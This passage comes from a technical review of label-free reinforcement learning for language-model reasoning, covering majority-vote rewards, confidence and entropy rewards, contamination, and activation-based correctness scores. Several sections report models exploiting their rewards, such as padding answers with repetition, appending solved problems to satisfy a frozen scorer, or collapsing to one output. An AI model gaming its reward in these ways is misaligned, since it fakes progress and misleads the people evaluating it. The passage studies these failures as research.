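| Questions in batch | Misdirection, ρ_e = 0 | Misdirection, ρ_e = 0.02 | Misdirection, ρ_e = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| 1,024 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

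With no shrinkage, a misdirection of 0.40 turns the update by about 22 degrees, and a misdirection of 0.80 turns it by about 39 degrees. In the last column, larger batches make the direction worse.

### What the gradients showed

To check this on real models, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response. They could then use the same samples to compute the update that any reward would have produced.

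Comparing the updates directly would be misleading, because even two true-label updates computed from different questions agree only partly. They therefore split the questions into halves and measured three cosines: between the vote-based update on one half and the true-label update on the other (X), between two true-label updates (Y), and between two vote-based updates (Z). The ratio

$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

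estimates what the cosine between the two kinds of update would be with unlimited questions. Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.

| Model | True label with true label | Vote with true label | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
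| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

The two updates pointed in the same direction on average, within the precision of the measurement. The measurement was less precise for the Llama models, whose intervals include an angle of about 20 degrees between the updates.

The errors on different questions were also nearly unrelated to each other. On questions that Qwen3-4B-Base mostly got wrong, the average cosine between two questions' errors was 0.0002. The average was 0.0066 for true-label gradients and 0.0007 for a random reward, which has no consistent direction.

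They then compared different rewards on the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base responses. In some cases they flipped a share of the true-label rewards at random. In others they flipped the same share based on response length, giving 0 to the longest correct responses and 1 to the shortest wrong ones.

| Reward | Share of wrong rewards | Error coherence | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% flipped at random | 9.8% | 0.0008 | 1.003 |
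| 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 0.0012 | 1.011 |
| 30% flipped at random | 30.8% | 0.0002 | 1.036 |
| 10% flipped by length | 9.7% | 0.048 | 0.773 |
| 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.043 | 0.287 |
| 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | 0.042 | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.0003 | 0.997 |
| Answer of one random sample | 18.9% | 0.0063 | 0.961 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.054 | 0.982 |

The rows for random flips mainly confirm the method, because simple algebra already predicts their result. Flipping each reward with probability ε multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε, so at 30% the update keeps its direction but is only 40% as long. The majority-vote row is the main finding, because a model's own mistakes may not be as unrelated as random ones.

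The result also depends on the size of the errors and on whether they point across the true-label update or along it, not just on how coherent they are. The learned reward model had the most coherent errors in the table, yet its update stayed close to the true-label one.

It is less clear what the true-label gradients have in common. It could be better reasoning, but much of it could be learning to finish a response and box the answer, which the model can learn from either votes or true labels. The share of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses from which the program could extract an answer rose from 67% when training began to 84% by step 8 of the true-label run.

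A result in the appendix supports the same conclusion. The main analysis left out 92 of the 256 questions in a batch because all their samples were right or all were wrong. Adding them made the vote-based update about 40% longer but barely changed its corrected cosine, which was 0.985. The vote can't separate right from wrong samples on these questions, so anything they contributed in the true-label direction came from something other than that distinction. A format-only reward would have helped identify it, but the comparison did not include one.

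### Where true labels still win

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions in the same order, once with votes and once with true labels. After 20 steps, single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true labels. Majority accuracy over 64 samples started at 74.7% and reached 77.2% with votes and 84.5% with true labels. Training on votes produced about nine tenths of the gain from true labels in single-sample accuracy, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy.

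The gap also appeared at step 10 on the hardest problems, where two runs trained on true labels averaged 59.0% and two trained on votes averaged 54.1%. The two runs of each kind differed by only about one point, although the paper describes the gap as comparable to the variation between runs. Batches of 512 questions did not clearly close the gap, so errors within single updates are probably not the cause.

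Errors may build up from one update to the next. Over nine steps of the vote-trained run, the average cosine similarity between the errors at two different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true-label gradients. The total error grew slightly faster than a random walk would, but more slowly than the true-label signal. Nine steps are too few to show whether this continues.

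Votes from the current model also worked better than votes from the original one. At step 20, the original model's majority answers were almost as accurate (33% correct, against 35%), but they produced only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98% for current votes. Their misdirection was only slightly larger. This may be why Shafayat and colleagues reached similar accuracy with fixed labels, since updates whose main fault is being too small only slow training down.

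### Rewards that contain no information

Some models may improve under almost any reward, in which case gains from wrong votes need no special explanation. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) selected questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer got wrong and rewarded only responses that matched the wrong answer. In the paper's first version, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points when training used true labels.

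There are two proposed reasons why training on wrong answers might help. First, many wrong answers are nearly right, so rewarding them also reinforces mostly sound reasoning. Second, the reward partly trains the model to format its answers, as the majority reward does.

The gains from random rewards need a different explanation, because such rewards favour no response on average. Shao and colleagues trace the gains to the cap that GRPO puts on each update. If the cap stops a token's probability from rising by more than 20%, a token at 0.50 can go no higher than 0.60. A token at 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the cap never blocks its rise. Random updates therefore tend to favour tokens that were already likely. When Shao and colleagues removed the cap, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

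For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one likely habit was writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The model did this in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, and 60.9% of those responses were correct, compared with 35.0% of the others. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of responses with code above 90%. Starting each response with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. But code can't be the whole explanation, because rewarding wrong answers worked just as well on MATH-500 when Shao and colleagues gave no reward to responses containing Python.

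Random and wrong rewards mostly failed on both OLMo and Llama models. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models and found that it often gave no gain outside the Qwen family. That conflicts with the gain Zuo and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The difference may come from the training set-up.

Later studies differ on how much the cap explains. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that the cap makes a model more certain under random rewards, but that greater certainty alone is not enough to improve accuracy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards on strings of random tokens. For OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the outcome differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The instruction seems to bring out useful behaviour that random updates can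 reinforce.

The gradient measurements by Wilson and colleagues don't rule out this mechanism. They measured updates before the cap takes effect, when a random reward has no direction. But their training runs made two updates per step, so the cap could have contributed to the accuracy gains.

### Test questions the model has already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the Qwen gains come mostly from memory. They gave models the first 60% of each test question and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

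| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, which is strong evidence that it had seen many of them in training. The AIME 2024 figure is six questions out of 30, so memory may account for some of TTRL's gain there as well. Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen3 models, so memory may also explain part of the rise on AIME 2024 and AMC in the 32-question experiment.

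Their second test used newly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps to avoid leaked questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when the reward measured closeness to the true answer, and its final score was higher than the best of 16 samples from the model before this training. Random rewards and rewards for the model's own wrong majority answers gave at most small, unstable gains that faded on the longer problems.

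We think this shows that wrong votes don't reliably help on new material, but it doesn't show that ordinary voting fails there, because Wu and colleagues did not train on a normal mix of right and wrong votes. Long decimal arithmetic also differs from competition mathematics, and the model may have less useful prior behaviour there for any reward to strengthen.

Contamination does not explain all of the improvement either. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* compared models trained with and without leaked test questions. Reinforcement learning made leaked material resurface, but it also improved results on similar benchmarks that had not leaked. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, suggest how much improvement may remain without contamination. Rewards other than true labels changed accuracy on that test by between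 −0.4 and +4.5 points, while random and wrong rewards raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 10 points.

### One update and many updates

The cancelling of errors and the sharpening theorem describe different situations, so they don't contradict each other. The theorem applies to many updates on one question, while Wilson and colleagues describe a single update over many different questions. Their training runs lasted 26 steps, each with 256 questions drawn from a set of 29,000, so the model had little chance to settle on a wrong answer through repetition.

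Early in a run, the errors cancel and the model improves on questions it has never seen. Later in the same run, the model becomes more certain and its errors may begin to agree. The collapsed model that answered 1 to every question is the extreme case, because every wrong vote pushes towards the same output. Peize Ding's shared parameter would produce coherent errors of this kind. Nobody has measured error coherence throughout a collapse, so the link between the two is our inference.

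The 32-question experiment fits the cancelling account less well than it seems to. The batch was small, nearly every label was wrong, and every step reused the same questions, which Wilson and colleagues expect to make errors accumulate. The errors may have done so little damage because the votes soon became nearly unanimous, at which point training almost stopped.

In longer runs with deliberately wrong labels, the results depended heavily on the model and task. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced a share of the true labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models did worse on the same subjects once half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph problems. Llama's training reward on mathematics rose almost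 as fast with wrong labels as with right ones, which suggests that the models were memorising answers.

Rahman and colleagues also found that majority-vote training failed on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the models for which Wilson and colleagues measured a corrected cosine of about 1. A good direction at the first update therefore does not guarantee a good training run.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and similarly concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one of these studies, Zhu and colleagues trained a model entirely on its own wrong answers, and it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean labels. This small loss is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. In another study, Egashira and colleagues rewarded any response containing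 the word "python", whether or not it was correct. Accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct reward.

### Tasks where the errors should add up

Wilson and colleagues predict that voting will do worst, relative to true labels, where many questions share the same error. They give widely held misconceptions as an example, but these count as coherent only if the errors come from something the questions have in common. A model might repeat one myth about bats and another about the Great Wall of China, and training on those two mistakes could push its weights in unrelated directions.

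Several kinds of task fit that description:

- Physics or finance questions that all call for a rule the model misapplies, such as a wrong sign convention.
- Multiple-choice tests on which the model favours a particular letter when it is unsure.
- Test sets made of many variants of a few questions.
- Open-ended tasks on which the model prefers a style, such as short answers, whether or not it suits the question.

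Small test sets are a separate problem because errors cancel only in a large batch. Wilson and colleagues estimated, for three models, how many questions it takes for the shared part of the true-label gradients to outweigh the part specific to each question. The threshold ranged from 37 to 66 questions, depending on the model. AIME has only 30, so their account explains training on large, varied sets better than it explains TTRL's best-known result.

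The prediction about shared misconceptions remains untested. Wilson and colleagues measured gradients only on mathematics and created shared errors artificially, with a length rule. The collapse that Fan and colleagues saw on four-option AMC problems is consistent with the prediction, but they did not measure error coherence, and having fewer options also makes lucky hits rarer, which could also explain the collapse. A direct test would measure error coherence on a task with a known shared mistake, then train one copy of the model on votes and another on true labels. Both steps need true labels, so someone without them could not use error coherence as a warning.

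## Confidence and entropy as rewards

Researchers can also compute a reward from the model's token probabilities, giving each response a higher score when the model was more certain while writing it. Unlike majority voting, this method doesn't need final answers that a program can compare, so researchers can also apply it to code or open-ended text. Training on these scores sharpens the model, as majority voting does, but the choice of formula strongly affects how the training fails.

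### The formulas

For a response with tokens y₁ to y_T, let p_t(v) be the probability the model gives token v at step t, and let V be the model's vocabulary size.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which runs GRPO with self-certainty as the only reward:

$$r_{\text{self-certainty}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t) = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}\log\big(V\,p_t(v)\big).$$

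U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. The reward is high when the model's predictions are far from uniform.

Two other methods reward low entropy. They are RENT, from Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, and EM-RL, from Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. The token-level version is

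$$r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

Self-certainty and entropy can differ on which prediction is more confident. With a vocabulary of four tokens, one prediction might assign them probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, and another 49.9%, 49.9%, 0.1% and 0.1%. The first has lower entropy (0.17 against 0.71), but the second has higher self-certainty (2.42 against 2.08). Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it mostly measures how close to zero the probabilities of unlikely tokens are. It can be high even when two continuations are equally likely.

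EM-RL also has a version that rewards the log-probability of the sampled response. Later comparisons, including *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), divide this by the response's length, which gives the mean log-probability that researchers also use to rank answers. When used as a reward, this mean is often called "trajectory-level entropy", although it uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.

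RLSC, from Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, rewards the raw probability of the whole response:

$$r_{\text{prob}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(y_t).$$

The average of this reward over the model's own responses is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible responses, which is the chance that two independent responses are identical. Li and colleagues present this as the principle behind majority voting. But majority voting compares only final answers, while this reward counts two correct solutions as a disagreement if their wording differs.

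The raw probabilities of long responses are also extremely small. If each token in a 500-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻²³. RLSC's published algorithm weights each response by its probability plus a constant, for which Li and colleagues suggest 0.1. For long responses, the constant makes up almost all of the weight, so confident and unconfident responses count almost equally. RLSC's results are therefore weak evidence about confidence as a reward.

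Those results are also hard to separate from the effects of formatting. After 10 or 20 training steps on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH-500. However, the untrained model scored 69.0% when Liu and colleagues tested it without a prompt template, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it often failed to function properly in their set-up. On GPQA-Diamond, the 1.5B version fell from 19.2% to 15.8%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that many responses contained no usable answer.

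### Why some rewards favour brevity and others repetition

The table compares three responses from a model with only two possible tokens at each step. The short response has 5 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8. The worked response has 50 tokens, each at 0.9. The padded response is the worked one followed by 200 tokens of repetition, each at 0.999. Their probability is so high because the next token is easy to predict once a model has begun to repeat itself.

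| Response | Raw probability | Mean log-probability | Mean entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.328 | −0.223 | 0.500 | 0.22 |
| Worked | 0.005 | −0.105 | 0.325 | 0.51 |
| Padded | 0.004 | −0.022 | 0.071 | 2.31 |

The short response has more than 60 times the raw probability of the longer one, even though the model was less sure of each token. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so extra reasoning always lowers the reward. Averaging can instead reward padding. The padding adds nothing to the solution, but it dilutes the uncertain steps with 200 near-certain ones and cuts mean entropy by almost four fifths.

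Self-certainty is also an average, and padding raises it too. This effect therefore explains the other rewards' failures better than it explains why self-certainty often takes longer to fail.

### Five rewards on one model

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k with each of these four rewards and with majority voting, after tuning the settings for each reward separately. They tracked response length, entropy and label accuracy. For the confidence rewards, label accuracy was how often the highest-scoring response was correct.

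| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline, with no collapse in one pass over the data |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline, with no collapse in one pass over the data |
| Raw probability | Responses became too short |
| Mean log-probability | Responses filled with repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Responses filled with repetition |

Averaging the log-probability over the response's length would probably reduce the bias towards short answers, as He and colleagues suggest, but they also tested that average as a reward, and it failed because the responses became repetitive. Zhao and colleagues found the same trade-off. Rewarding the total log-probability made Qwen2.5-3B's responses shrink rapidly, while rewarding the average made Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses too long and destabilised training.

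Tuning changed how soon the runs failed:

- Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 instead of 1.0 clearly delayed collapse for raw probability and both entropy-type rewards. With self-certainty, the model's entropy stayed high and its scores were lower.
- Making one update per batch, instead of many small ones, prevented early collapse for the same three rewards. Self-certainty was barely affected.
- Sampling 16 or more responses per question brought collapse forward for those three rewards but not for self-certainty.
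- A KL penalty made little difference to any of them.

None of these changes stopped the three less stable rewards from failing eventually. He et al. conclude that performance rises and then falls under every intrinsic reward, but their evidence is weaker for self-certainty. It stayed stable at every number of samples they tried, but it also produced little improvement, and a reward that barely changes the model's accuracy would look stable on this test.

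### Intuitor on mathematics and code

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from the MATH training set, using true answers, majority votes or self-certainty as the reward. They then tested it on mathematics and on two kinds of programming task it had not trained on. In LiveCodeBench, the model writes programs to solve competition problems, and in CRUXEval-O, it predicts the output of a given program. The table shows percentage accuracy.

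| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority votes | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

On mathematics, training with self-certainty as the reward scored within about three points of training with true answers. More surprisingly, training on mathematics without labels improved programming more than training with labels did. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewarding the whole response instead of only its final answer. The trained model more often explained its reasoning before writing a program.

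The advantage on LiveCodeBench depended on the KL penalty. The model scored 8.1% with a penalty of 0, 9.0% with 0.0001, 15.3% with 0.005 and 13.0% with 0.01. The two lowest settings left it slightly worse than before training. MATH-500 scores stayed between 59.8% and 61.8%, so someone tuning the penalty on mathematics alone would have had little reason to prefer 0.005.

On LiveCodeBench, the advantage also disappeared in larger models. Qwen2.5-7B scored 19.0% when trained with self-certainty and 20.0% with true answers, while Qwen2.5-14B scored 30.0% with self-certainty and 29.6% with true answers. On CRUXEval-O, self-certainty stayed about four points ahead for both models. Neither reward improved programming much in OLMo-2-7B, an open model from a different family.

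Part of the gain came from learning to respond in a usable form. The untrained 7B model scored 2.6% on LiveCodeBench, below the 3B model's 9.3%. In one published example, the 3B model returned the prompt's empty code placeholder until at least step 20 of training, then wrote an incorrect program at step 30 and a correct one at step 40. The change from an incorrect program to a correct one is more than a formatting improvement, but the example covers only one problem.

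Zhao and colleagues report that self-certainty resists exploitation if the current model computes it. When they used a frozen copy of the original model as the scorer, the trained model learned to append a second, already solved problem, much like the padding in the example above. Around step 100, response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues found the reverse for voting, where labels fixed in advance made training more stable. This is probably because padding doesn't help an answer match a fixed label, whereas a frozen scorer can give a high score to any predictable text.

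Even with the current model as scorer, the larger models needed a different set-up. With the original set-up, Qwen2.5-7B solved the given problem and then started on an unrelated one, and training made this worse. Zhao and colleagues simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and drew more samples per question, after which training was stable. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B stayed near zero accuracy, probably because it could not follow the chat format.

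They also compared self-certainty with token-level entropy as a reward. Training with the entropy reward led Qwen2.5-1.5B to output the same character whatever the question. Qwen2.5-3B's performance declined steadily over two passes through the data with the entropy reward, but stayed at its peak with self-certainty. The formula they print for the entropy reward has the wrong sign and would reward uncertainty, but a model that repeats one character has plainly become more certain, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

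Zhang and colleagues got a much worse result from self-certainty than Zhao and colleagues did with the same model, training set, prompt and number of problems per step. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B rose from 52.4% to 58.3% on MATH-500 by step 20, then fell to 49.6% by step 60. Zhao and colleagues' run reached 61.2% after 58 steps. The cause could be a setting such as the learning rate, but this is difficult to check because Zhao and colleagues give a KL penalty of 0.005 in their main text and 0.0005 in their appendix, and the learning rates also differ by a factor of ten.

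### "No Free Lunch": early gains and later losses

Zhang and colleagues trained five models on the MATH training set, using self-certainty, mean log-probability or token-level entropy as the reward. They argue that the three rewards are partly equivalent because all three lower the model's entropy. But their proof for self-certainty differentiates the reward directly, while GRPO treats it as a fixed score for each response. This difference matters in practice, since Zhao and colleagues found that optimising self-certainty directly led to collapse.

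The table shows results for two of the rewards, as percentage accuracy after a given number of training steps.

| Model and reward | MATH-500, step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 80 | AIME 2025, step 0 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 45.4 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 | collapsed | collapsed | 0 | collapsed |
| Qwen3-1.7B, self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 53.2 | 26.9 | 19.2 |
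| Qwen3-1.7B, entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 70.2 | 26.9 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 50.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 78.8 | 50.0 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 67.0 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 0 | 3.8 |

Most of the runs that improved did so early and then declined, with some large exceptions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was still improving at step 80. The entropy reward collapsed on Qwen2.5-3B but beat self-certainty by a wide margin on MATH-500 for both Qwen3 models, so the ranking He and colleagues found on one model does not hold for all models.

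The two Qwen3-4B runs also show that a single benchmark can mislead. With the entropy reward, the model gained almost 20 points on MATH-500 and lost 19 on AIME 2025. AIME scores are multiples of 1/26, so the loss is probably only five questions, but the run with the self-certainty reward moved in the same direction. The contrast is probably due to the output limits, which Zhang and colleagues set at 3,072 tokens per response on MATH-500 and 20,480 on AIME. In their examples, Qwen3-1.7B reaches a correct answer on MATH-500, then rechecks it until the response is cut off. A reward that shortens reasoning helps when the limit is that tight, but it can hurt when the model has room to use the extra steps.

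Zhang and colleagues counted Qwen2.5-3B's answers separately by correctness and format. Over the first 20 steps of training, the number of MATH-500 responses that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 260 to 288. The number that were correct in any format went from 291 to 289, so the whole early gain came from formatting. By step 40 the number of correct answers had fallen to 261. Zhang and colleagues report 235, but they seem to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers, because the individual counts add up to 261.

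One explanation for the decline is the loss of transition words, such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a point where the model reconsiders. On this account, an untrained model is too uncertain, and training first corrects this, then makes the model overconfident. In an example that fits this account, the original Qwen3-1.7B was asked for the remainder of a polynomial division, found −13x + 3 and kept checking until it ran out of tokens. After 40 training steps with the entropy reward, it gave that answer promptly. After 80 steps, it added the coefficients incorrectly and gave −5x + 3 without checking.

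The word counts fit the account less well. In Qwen3-4B trained on self-certainty, transition words fell from 5.3% to 4.4% of words by step 20 and then hardly changed, but accuracy on both benchmarks dropped sharply between steps 20 and 40. In Qwen2.5-3B and its instruction-tuned version, the share of transition words nearly halved over the first 20 steps, while the base model's score rose and the instruction-tuned model's fell. Losing these words may contribute to the decline, but their frequency alone doesn't predict accuracy.

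### Does initial entropy decide the outcome?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that confidence rewards help base models, which have only general pretraining, but fail on instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. They attribute the difference to the base models' higher initial entropy.

To test the idea, they blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each blend on self-certainty. The base model and the blends with up to 15% instruction-tuned weights started with entropies between 0.49 and 0.83, and all improved clearly. The 20% blend (0.44) and the fully instruction-tuned model (0.38) improved little or not at all.

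But blending changes much more than entropy. A model with more of the instruction-tuned weights probably formats its answers better from the start, and the early gain came from better formatting. High entropy and poor formatting occur together in these models, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The grouping of models is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues count Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B as base models, but Alibaba puts "Base" in the names of its base versions, and He and colleagues describe Qwen3-1.7B as instruction-aligned. The long self-checking in the examples is typical of a model trained to reason. If these two are not base models, two of the four models that improved were already post-trained, and the evidence against instruction-tuned models comes mainly from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

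Such models improved in other experiments. Intuitor raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.6% to 47.6% on MATH-500 and a fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B from 30.2% to 37.2%. Prabhudesai and colleagues report gains from RENT on six instruction-tuned models, though they trained the models mostly on the test questions.

He and colleagues reply that the base models Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed early in their runs even though they had started with higher entropy than versions fine-tuned on worked examples, which lasted longer. He and colleagues therefore see entropy as a consequence of sharpening, not as what determines the outcome.

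This reply answers a somewhat different claim. Zhang and colleagues used entropy to predict whether training helps at first, while He and colleagues looked mainly at how long training lasts before it collapses. A base model could gain more in the first 20 steps and still collapse earlier. He and colleagues ran this comparison only with majority votes, and the fine-tuned models differ from the base models in knowledge as well as entropy. Other results from He and colleagues show that the type of further training matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached a majority reward of 1.0 by step 180, as the base model did, but the version trained on long worked reasoning stayed well below 1.0. Among the Llama models, the instruction-tuned one lasted longest.

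Changing the sampling temperature tests the effect of entropy more cleanly than comparing models, because raising it increases entropy without changing the weights. In He and colleagues' runs, the higher temperature delayed collapse for three of the four confidence rewards. Across models, however, higher entropy went with earlier collapse. This reversal suggests that the differences between models come from something else that varies with entropy, such as how well each model's confidence tracks correctness.

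Large gains do not require lower entropy. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by 27.4 points on MATH-500 when trained only with a term that encourages higher entropy. If pushing entropy in either direction helps this model, its early gains on MATH-500 are poor evidence that greater confidence improves reasoning. They fit better with a reduction in repetition and formatting problems, which almost any training seems to produce.

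Formatting and leaked test questions may not explain all of the gains. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* describes a seven-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on data cleared of benchmark questions. About ten steps of entropy minimisation on one unlabelled example improved its mathematics, logic and coding. Leaked answers can't explain that result, but better formatting could. The paper's earlier version, *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), found that lowering entropy beyond a certain point may harm reasoning, so even these very short runs need a stopping rule.

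## Reading correctness from hidden activations

Votes and token probabilities both come from the output of a model's last layer. Hidden activations are the numbers that every layer computes for each token. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, and each computes 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer adds two updates to the numbers it receives, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a feed-forward network, which transforms the result.

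Activations can therefore hold information that barely affects the next word. For instance, they might differ depending on whether an earlier figure in the working is wrong, even when the most likely next word is the same. But they can't supply knowledge the model lacks, so Althoubi's limit on guessed answers applies here too.

### Chain-of-Embedding

Wang and colleagues designed Chain-of-Embedding (CoE) to judge an answer from its activations alone, without labels, token probabilities or extra samples. The calculation has four steps:

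1. At each layer, average the activations over all the answer's tokens. In a model with L layers this gives a path of points from h₀, before the first layer, to h_L, after the last.
2. For each step along the path, measure its length and the angle between its two end points, as seen from the origin.
3. Divide each length by the straight-line distance from h₀ to h_L, and each angle by the angle between h₀ and h_L.
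4. Subtract the second ratio from the first, and average over all the steps.

$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}{\lVert h_L-h_0\rVert}-\frac{\angle(h_l,h_{l+1})}{\angle(h_0,h_L)}\right)$$

A higher score should mean the answer is more likely to be right. Suppose each point had only two coordinates and a two-step path ran from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If the path passes through (3, 3), each step is 2.55 times the straight-line distance between the endpoints and covers half the angle between them, so the score is 2.55 − 0.5 = 2.05. If it passes through (−0.5, −0.5) instead, each step is 1.12 times that distance and covers 1.5 times that angle, so the score is 1.12 − 1.5 = −0.38.

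The distinction in psychology between quick intuition and slower deliberation led Wang and colleagues to expect a more roundabout path for correct answers. The analogy is loose, since every token passes through the same number of layers whether the answer is right or wrong. Their measurements are better support. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, correct answers had longer steps and smaller angles on all four kinds of task they examined.

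A second version, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow with that length and angle, averages the arrows, and uses the length of the average arrow as the score. This reduces the distortion from a single abnormally long step. The table gives the average AUROC over seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The last column gives the best average among ten other label-free methods, most of which use token probabilities or repeated samples.

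| Task | Benchmarks | CoE-R | CoE-C | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH | 0.694 | 0.752 | 0.661 |
| Reasoning | CommonsenseQA, TheoremQA | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.552 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 0.637 | 0.639 | 0.561 |
| Reading comprehension | Belebele | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.593 |

CoE was clearly useful on mathematics, where CoE-C reached 0.843 for Qwen2-72B. On the other tasks it ranked answers only moderately well, though competing methods did worse. CoE adds about a millisecond to an answer that takes over 12 seconds to generate.

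The choice of version can matter a lot. On mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, CoE-C scored 0.772 but CoE-R scored 0.384, which means it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Step length alone scored 0.749, so the angle term must have caused the reversal, which no one could have noticed without labels.

### Circe and StALT

CoE follows the combined effect of each layer's two updates. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Circe*, also looked at how the two interact. For each layer, they run the feed-forward network F with and without that layer's attention update a, and take the difference:

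$$\Delta m_\ell = F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}+a_\ell)-F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

They then measure how closely this difference aligns in direction with the attention updates from up to four layers earlier. They hypothesize that closer alignment reflects more coherent processing. The final score, Circe, is a weighted sum of this alignment, the CoE-R score and a confidence score based on the mean log-probability.

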